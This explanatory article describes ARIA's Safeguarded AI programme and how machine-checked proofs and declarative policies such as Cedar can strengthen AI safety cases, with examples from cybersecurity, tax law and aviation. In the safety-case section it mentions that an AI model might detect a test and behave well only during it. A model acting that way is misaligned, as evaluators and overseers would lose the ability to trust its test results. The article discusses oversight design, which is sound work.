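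ARIA's call for proposals *Safeguarded AI* (2026) offered £20 million for security software with machine-checked proofs. Past proofs of this kind were extremely laborious. The seL4 microkernel, the core of an operating system, took about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code, or fewer than two lines per working day. ARIA hopes that AI will make such work practical, and cites a 2025 benchmark in which language models wrote programs with proofs from formal specifications. They succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. These figures are probably out of date, since models have improved a lot since then. The benchmark also supplied the specifications, so its results don't cover the work of writing them. As proofs become easier to produce, Ammann expects trust to depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, and one part of the programme studies how people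 can check them.

Cybersecurity suits this approach because the world model can be small. An attacker on a network can only send bits to a machine, so engineers can describe everything the attacker might do. ARIA's call excludes attacks that don't fit this description, such as tricking employees, exploiting misconfigured systems and tampering with suppliers. ARIA cites estimates that the attacks proofs could prevent account for 30–40% of the cost of cyberattacks, so even perfect proofs everywhere would leave the other 60–70%.

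ARIA also acknowledges that a specification may be incomplete, that real attackers may do things the threat model omits, and that the hardware and software beneath a proved program may have faults. It therefore planned to have an independent team attack each system for one week in every eight. These attacks test assumptions that the proof depends on but can't establish.

By the autumn of 2026, ARIA had chosen eight cybersecurity projects, with aims ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. Earlier it had funded 22 theory projects, listed in ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. One of them, led by Komendantskaya and Robert Atkey, develops a quantitative logic for verified machine learning. Among the physical applications, a team working on medicine supply chains has interviewed more than 80 professionals, built mathematical models and begun working with companies.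 These results are early, and the programme has not yet met its original aim of showing that a powerful AI system can run part of the physical economy under a proved guarantee. The change of plan makes it unlikely to do so by the end of 2027.

### Proofs in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. OpenAI called for safety cases in September 2026. Two years earlier, Dalrymple and colleagues had asked for safety cases that quantify risks based on tests, theory or both.

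The evidence in a safety case for an AI system comes mostly from tests, which support weaker conclusions than one might think. Dalrymple and colleagues write that if a self-driving car covers a million miles without a test driver having to intervene, its failure rate is probably below one per million miles. But a car with exactly that failure rate would have a 37% chance of completing the million miles without a failure. With 95% confidence, the developer can claim only that the rate is below three failures per million miles. Even this assumes that conditions stay the same, and other drivers might become more aggressive once they are used to such cars.

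A declarative specification can replace some of the tests with a proof and show what the remaining tests have to establish. Suppose a company claims that its AI agent never emails a confidential file to an outsider. If the rule is written in a policy language such as Cedar, a solver can prove that the policy refuses every request to send a file labelled "confidential" outside the company. The safety case then still has to show that

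- every email the agent sends passes through the check,
- confidential files, and any text copied from them, have the right label, and
- the company is running the policy that the solver checked.

An engineer can inspect the first and third. For the second, the company can examine a random sample of unlabelled files. If it finds nothing confidential in 3,000 of them, it can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.1% of all unlabelled files should have had a label. A reviewer can see which evidence supports each part of the claim. If the company changes the policy, the solver can repeat the proof in a fraction of a second.

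The proof also avoids a problem with testing AI models. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that a model might detect a test and behave well only during it. A check outside the model doesn't depend on the model's good behaviour, provided the agent can't bypass the check.

Regulators also need to know that a proof applies to the system actually in use. Ammann lists this among the programme's open problems, along with the need for proofs that outsiders can check without seeing a company's secrets. For many claims in a safety case, such as the claim that a model doesn't manipulate its users, nobody has a specification to prove. These claims have to rely on tests, monitoring and limits on what the model can do.

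### Where the specification already exists

Some fields had precise rules long before anyone wanted to verify an AI system. Access control is one, and the names and permissions in an access policy are already stored on the company's computers. A proof about the policy therefore depends on few other assumptions, and those are easy to check.

Tax law contains exact rates and thresholds, so a solver could prove that a tax program never charges someone whose income is below the allowance. Other questions in tax law, such as whether an expense was really for business, need human judgement. A person has to supply the answers to these, and the program takes them as facts.

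Aviation engineers have long worked with formal requirements and strict certification. The requirements for the ACAS Xu networks, for example, were precise enough for a verifier to find violations. However, a proof about such a network doesn't cover failures caused by a faulty sensor.

With open-ended conduct, by contrast, writing the specification is most of the problem. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* gives the example of an AI system for medical diagnosis. Its specification is to diagnose diseases precisely and recommend effective treatment, and its world model is a model of the human body. No verifier could use either today. The hospital could still run every prescription such a system writes through the drug-interaction program. The proof would cover the listed pairs, but it would not show that the diagnosis was right or that the patient needed any of the drugs.
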